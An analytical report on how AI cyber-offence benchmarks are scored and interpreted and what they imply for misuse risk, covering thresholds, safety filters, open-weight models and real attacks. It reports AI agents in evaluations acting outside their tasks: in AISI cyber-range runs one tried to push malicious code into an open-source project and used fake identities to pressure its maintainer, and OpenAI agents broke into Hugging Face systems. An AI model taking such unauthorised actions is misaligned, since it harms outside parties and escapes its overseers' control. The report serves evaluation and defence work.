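METR (2026) suggests that a model's score alone is enough if the budget was reasonable and extra spending barely changes the score. If the score is still rising, the tester needs a measure that takes spending into account. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6's score levelled off long before the time limit, so the score alone is enough. Mythos Preview's score was still rising at the limit, so it means little unless the limit is reported with it.

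A single model's score can also understate what an attacker could do with several models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had only 91 successes in common in ExploitGym. Between them, they solved 186 tasks, 29 more than Mythos Preview alone.

### Repeated runs

A model can get different results on the same task because its output is partly random. To measure this, Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on all the KEX-bench tasks five more times, with a reference proof of concept for each task. It solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks per run, with an average of 10.2 (40.8%), but it solved 21 (84%) in at least one of the five runs.

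If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. With p = 0.408 and k = 5, this comes to about 93%. The same calculation for Windows gives about 75%, which is much further from the real result.

| | Linux (25 tasks) | Windows (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
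| Average score per run | 40.8% | 24.0% |
| Range | 8 to 13 tasks | 3 to 6 tasks |
| Predicted share solved at least once | 93% (about 23 tasks) | 75% (about 15 tasks) |
| Actual share solved at least once | 84% (21 tasks) | 35% (7 tasks) |

The prediction is too high because tasks are not equally hard. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. It will average 40% per run, but it will solve at most half of the tasks over five runs, because more attempts only help with tasks it can sometimes solve.

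Task difficulty clearly varied on Windows, where all 24 successes in the five runs came from the same seven tasks. GPT-5.4 solved those seven about 69% of the time and never solved the other 13. The gap on Linux is much smaller. If all 25 tasks were equally hard, chance alone would produce a result of 21 or lower about one time in ten, so the Linux figures by themselves don't prove that difficulty varied.

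SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does without its source code, shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the tasks were all equally difficult, with a 55.9% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four.

This arithmetic also applies to GPT-6 Astra's two scores on V8 flaws. If 39% is its average success rate per attempt on the newer flaws, it would exploit between 39% and about 92% of them at least once in five independent attempts. The lower figure applies if it always succeeds on the same flaws, and the higher one if all the flaws are equally hard. Compared on the same basis, the drop from 100% could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 61 points.

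An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target can keep trying after many failures, so the share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant than the average success rate per attempt. The average matters more when each failure could alert the target's owner.

Repeated runs also show how much of a difference between models could be due to luck. A single Linux run of KEX-bench could have given GPT-5.4 eight successes or 13, so a gap of three or four tasks between two agents is weak evidence that one is better. Chance matters less in ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Reporting the best of several results biases scores upward, because the best result is partly due to luck. OpenAI's announcement reports scores this way, giving each model's highest at any level of reasoning effort.

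### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is best. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. The benchmark therefore can't show whether more reasoning makes the model better at exploiting V8, or whether any later model is better.

OpenAI has retired two tests because its models now pass them easily. One was an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises with a deliberate flaw and a hidden secret. The other was CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications. OpenAI had used both to judge whether models had reached the High level of cyber capability in its safety policy, but they can't help it decide whether a model has reached the next level, Critical.

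Replacement benchmarks can become too easy almost immediately. OpenAI added SRE-Bench to its tests for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. Contamination is unlikely to explain this score, because the benchmark's creators wrote its 19 programs privately.

Saturation is one reason to replace capture-the-flag tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also describes them as too simple and unrealistic, with little to represent the defenders who watch a real network for intruders. AISI has therefore built larger simulated networks, called cyber ranges, with several operating systems and defensive tools.

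Replacing a test interrupts the record of progress, because scores on the old and new tests can't go on one trend line. It is also hard to keep a test's flaws out of training data while letting outsiders check the results. Anyone can rerun ExploitBench, but the flaws it tests are in the training data of new models. OpenAI avoided that problem for GPT-6 Astra by using a set of newer V8 flaws, but the set is internal, so outsiders have to trust the company's results. The newer flaws will have the same problem once OpenAI trains models on data from the summer of 2026.

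### Testing without the open internet

Testers have often given agents internet access because real attackers have it. An incident at AISI, disclosed in August 2026, showed that this can be dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it happened between 25 and 28 July, during 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability.

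In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

Errors in the instructions led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed. AISI also acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live.

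AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume after three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. It had already said that internet access would need a specific justification in future. In a later analysis (2026), AISI says that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

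AISI has restricted internet access without ruling it out. OpenAI went further by using an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the agent offline throughout each run and stops it from installing new software. These restrictions were meant to reduce cheating and make it harder for a model to escape. This version has 869 tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% is about 368 successes.

Offline tests are less realistic because a real attacker can download tools, read documentation and follow a project's latest changes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it noticed a fix less than an hour old. Without internet access, a model may score lower than it would in practice. But going offline also removes published answers, which can inflate scores. When a score falls after a test goes offline, as GPT-5.5's did on SEC-bench Pro's kernel tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from preventing cheating and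 how much from removing legitimate help.

A tester could put approved tools and documentation inside the closed environment. This would make the test somewhat more realistic, but the model would still lack the latest news about a target. OpenAI kept web access in its tests on a real browser and operating system, and had experts supervise the model. That is a reasonable compromise for a handful of targets but would be very expensive for hundreds.

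### Questions to ask about a reported score

The answers to a few questions usually determine what a score means. The table applies them to GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym.

| Question | Answer for this score |
|---|---|
| What counted as success? | Running unauthorised code through the intended flaw, with no partial credit |
| Who or what checked it? | A hidden secret and a judging agent |
| Could the model have seen the answers? | Possibly, since the flaws are public, though many have no published exploit |
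| Were safety filters on? | No |
| What was the budget? | No time limit, but a limit on tokens |
| Is it a typical result or the best of several? | The best across levels of reasoning effort |
| Did the model have internet access? | No |
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI, on its own model |

A reader should also ask which mitigations were on, how many attempts each task allowed, and whether anyone checked the records for cheating. If a company compares its new model with an older one, it matters whether both had the same budget and the same version of the test.

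The answers needn't all be ideal, but they should match the decision the score is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release should worry most about anything that could have made the score too low, such as a short time limit, a refusal or a missing tool. Someone choosing a model to check their own software should worry more about memorized solutions, and should ask for results on flaws newer than the model's training data.

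## From measured capability to misuse risk

A language model that writes an exploit in a test hasn't harmed anyone. To predict harm from its score, we have to accept a chain of claims, any of which could be false:

1. The model can write exploits in a test.
2. A malicious user can get the model to write them.
3. The model gives that user uplift, meaning they can do more with it than without it.
4. The systems they want to attack are exposed.
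5. The attack does damage before anybody stops it.

Exploit benchmarks are evidence for only the opening claim, so people who agree on the scores can still disagree about the danger. The danger also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency that already employs exploit writers would mainly gain speed from a model. A novice has more to gain but may not know what to do with a working exploit.

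### Capability thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds in advance so that test results determine which safeguards a model needs. The highest level for cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

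On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessment. Although this was much weaker than a finding that the model had reached Critical, OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

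On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, the first model to do so. The evidence included the perfect score on ExploitBench, the exploits for newer V8 flaws, and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later.

The published evidence doesn't fully match the condition about unknown vulnerabilities, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes working attacks on one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's announcement also states the condition more loosely than the policy does. The policy requires critical systems and no human intervention, while the announcement refers to "well-protected" systems and the absence of "a person guiding each step".

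The rating may still be right. OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published, and its system card describes test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The other condition is also enough by itself, and it has since gained outside support. According to Thesis9, AISI believes that its December network test, discussed below, showed the models devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target. It was also reasonable to act before the evidence was complete, because a mistaken Critical rating delays a product and inconveniences its users, while a missed one could put a powerful attack tool on general sale.

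OpenAI's threshold describes what the model can do, whoever is using it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead defined its cyber threshold by consequences. A model reached it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, had no fixed cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and suggested that models with advanced skills might need tiered access.

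OpenAI's definition is the easiest to test, because testers only have to observe the model. Google DeepMind's is closer to what people worry about, but applying it requires estimating uplift and harm, for which there is much less evidence.

### Filters and vetted access

Testers normally run models without the safety filters used in the public version, so they may measure an ability that attackers can't use. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before any tool call in 88.2% of cases, and it failed in the rest. This is strong evidence that filters work against someone who openly asks for an exploit, but weaker evidence that they work against a determined attacker, because nobody in the experiment tried to bypass them.

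OpenAI has tested how its models respond to deliberate attempts to obtain forbidden help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the requests to defeat earlier models, so neither figure shows how often the models refuse in ordinary use. According to the system card, these tests also leave out the filters and other protections that surround the model in public use. Even so, the safeguards are imperfect, since GPT-6 Astra gave disallowed help in some of the tests.

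The companies also restrict who can use a model's strongest abilities. OpenAI initially offered Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a vetted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI similarly intends the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals for a smaller group of approved security users, whose work it still monitors. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

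These restrictions affect defenders too. OpenAI has warned that its safeguards may pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In *The safety penalty*, for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack in progress, while the attackers work without such limits.

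Bianco's argument depends on attackers having capable, unrestricted models, an assumption that is partly true. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers are buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers and using cheap open models. Vetting therefore reduces the number of malicious users but does not exclude them all.

### Open-weight models

Filters and vetting work only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, ban anyone or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also points out that users can remove the safeguards a model came with.

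In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

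Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it did not use any of the 41 flaws to run code, while the most capable American models did so with an average of 20. If the 32% is the average share of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities that Kimi K3 achieved, a model that triggered every flaw but got no further would score about the same.

The agencies also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

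Kimi K3 once took over a whole simulated network, even though it couldn't complete a single V8 exploit. The network's builders had left a usable route through it, and there were no defenders to respond to alarms. Many real attacks also depend on finding an open route rather than on breaking a browser engine, so a model that scores zero for code execution can still be useful to attackers.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The agencies called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

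AISI has also estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones, by finding the earlier closed model that each one matches.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

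AISI estimates that open models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range describes the best open model on each test. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was released. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

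If the same lag applied to newer models, open models would match Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its estimate covers progress only up to February 2026 and open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April. Kimi K3 failed to run code in July, three months after Mythos Preview had done so through 18 flaws. That result is consistent with a lag of at least four months but doesn't show how long the lag is.

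The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and repair flaws before the same ability becomes available without filters. Defenders also benefit from open models, partly because no provider can interrupt their work. Open models are also cheap. At list prices, a full run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

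### Does a model make attackers more capable?

Access to a model matters only if it lets people do something they couldn't do without it, or do something faster or more cheaply. The best way to measure this is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their results.

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such a trial to estimate how much AI helps attackers below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the uplift was not statistically significant.

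The trial's statistically insignificant result is good evidence against a very large uplift from 2025 models, but not against a moderate one. In a simple comparison of two groups of about 78 people each, where roughly half succeed at a task, a difference smaller than about 16 percentage points would not normally count as significant.

RAND's study also ended before the leap in AI cyber capability in April 2026. Sperisen and colleagues compared agents from that month with human performance and concluded that AI had made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Unlike RAND's study, theirs tested what agents can do and didn't measure uplift, but that distinction matters less once an agent can do most of the work by itself. An agent runs commands and interprets the errors, whereas a chatbot leaves these steps to the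 novice, which may be where many of RAND's participants got stuck.

NeuroGrid was a three-day hacking competition with 36 challenges, and 120 of its 1,078 teams used AI agents under human supervision. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that these teams completed a significantly larger share of the challenges than the others did. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a great deal from AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

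If that pattern holds generally, AI most benefits people who were already dangerous. However, teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed from the rest in skill, motivation or preparation. The competition also predates April's new models, and later agents may need less expert supervision. A randomised trial with current agents and people of all skill levels would be far more informative than either study.

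### What exploit tests leave out

An exploit is only one part of an attack. Exploit benchmarks leave out most of the rest, including moving between machines, avoiding detection and finding what the attacker wants to steal or damage.

AISI's Zero Energy test covers more of these steps. This is the simulated network, with no planted way in, that both Astra models broke into. It represents an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Its security controls are stronger than those of The Last Ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results, all obtained with the models' cyber safeguards off.

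| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed on this network at least 74% of the time. This bound does not apply to other networks, because every run attacked the same one. The costs are more informative about attacks in general. At a few hundred dollars per attack, most criminals could afford the computing.

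The models' methods seem to have surprised AISI more than the outcome did. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem: they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier networks, where a model could get through by applying known techniques. This behavior makes the result more relevant to exploit writing than most network tests are.

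Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The set-up error mentioned earlier gave the models what AISI considers effectively a foothold, though they had no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, though a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in. But the lack of internet access made the task harder, and a real attacker could have spent longer than AISI did on getting the models to perform at their best. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it.

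The most important omission is human defenders, because Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team watching for intruders, so a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. Irregular's shorter exercises suggest that this matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for attacking networks and 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For evading detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Exploit tests do not measure this skill, which had hardly improved, so an organisation that watches its network closely may be much safer than the Zero Energy result implies.

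The NCSC attributes much of the risk to years of underinvestment. Its *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. An attacker who can choose among thousands of such organisations doesn't need a model that can break into a hardened one.

### AI in real attacks

In 2025 the security company Forescout found that models were weak at writing exploits and that criminals were sceptical of them. Both findings are now out of date. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group relied mainly on publicly available tools.

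*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers used agent software designed for security testing. One such program was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

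According to the NCSC, none of the exploited weaknesses were new. AI helped attackers search more thoroughly and work faster, at low cost, but gave them no fundamentally new abilities. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, which is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's unimpressive score for evasion. The agency warns that future tools may be quieter.

This is good evidence that language models help attackers work faster and at larger scale, but poor evidence that attackers are using them to write exploits for unknown vulnerabilities, the ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. Such attacks may be happening undetected, since you usually can't tell from an exploit who or what wrote it. But most of the publicly known cases so far involve AI applied to familiar weaknesses.

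The NCSC's statements also seem to conflict, but they can both be true. On 3 November, three weeks before it described the marked rise, its officials were pointing to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Attackers who switch to AI tools increase the number of AI-assisted attacks even if the total number of attacks stays the same. If the total does rise, it may still rise much less than the number of discovered vulnerabilities. To know how much harm AI has added, we would need to know how many of these attacks would have happened without it, and nobody has published that figure.

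Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym tasks when they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the intrusion. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details. Vetting users does not prevent a model from taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI now requires its safeguards to cover such actions as well as misuse by people.

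### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Defenders often have advantages over attackers, including private source code, earlier access to the best models and permission to test their own systems. A repair also protects every user who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately.

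This appears to be happening on a large scale. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates. Many of these flaws were probably of little use to an attacker, but finding out which ones matter can take longer than fixing them all.

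However, a patch protects nobody until users install it, and in the meantime attackers can learn from it. For a known vulnerability, the time available to an attacker is roughly

exposure = time until users have the patch − time until the attacker has an exploit

with both times counted from when the fix becomes visible. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, users typically waited 19 days. An attacker who needed two weeks to write an exploit would have had five days to use it, while one working at Claude Mythos Preview's speed would have had almost all 19.

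Once exploit writing takes hours, a faster model makes little difference to known vulnerabilities because little time is left to save. Exposure then depends almost entirely on how quickly patches reach users. Google's threat analysts had already found that the time between disclosure and widespread exploitation was shrinking before the models of April 2026 appeared. A thousand patches in a month may therefore make the kernel safer in the long run while also helping attackers find flaws to exploit on machines that are slow to update.

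In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term. Chismon's view is that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Autonomous defence isn't mature enough to rely on. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, whose agents could crash their own company's servers and cause the same damage as an attack. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server can move on to another target.

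This argument is a forecast about speed of adoption, so the balance could change as defensive tools improve. When Chismon made it in September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without any comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later reported more AI-assisted attacks, as Chismon predicted, but a few months of observations from one agency can't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more over several years.

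The practical advice depends little on who is right. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure also helps against unknown vulnerabilities, because an attacker can't send an exploit to a system they can't reach. Patching within hours is much harder for hospitals and factories that can't easily interrupt their machines, and they could remain exposed even if AI makes new software considerably safer.
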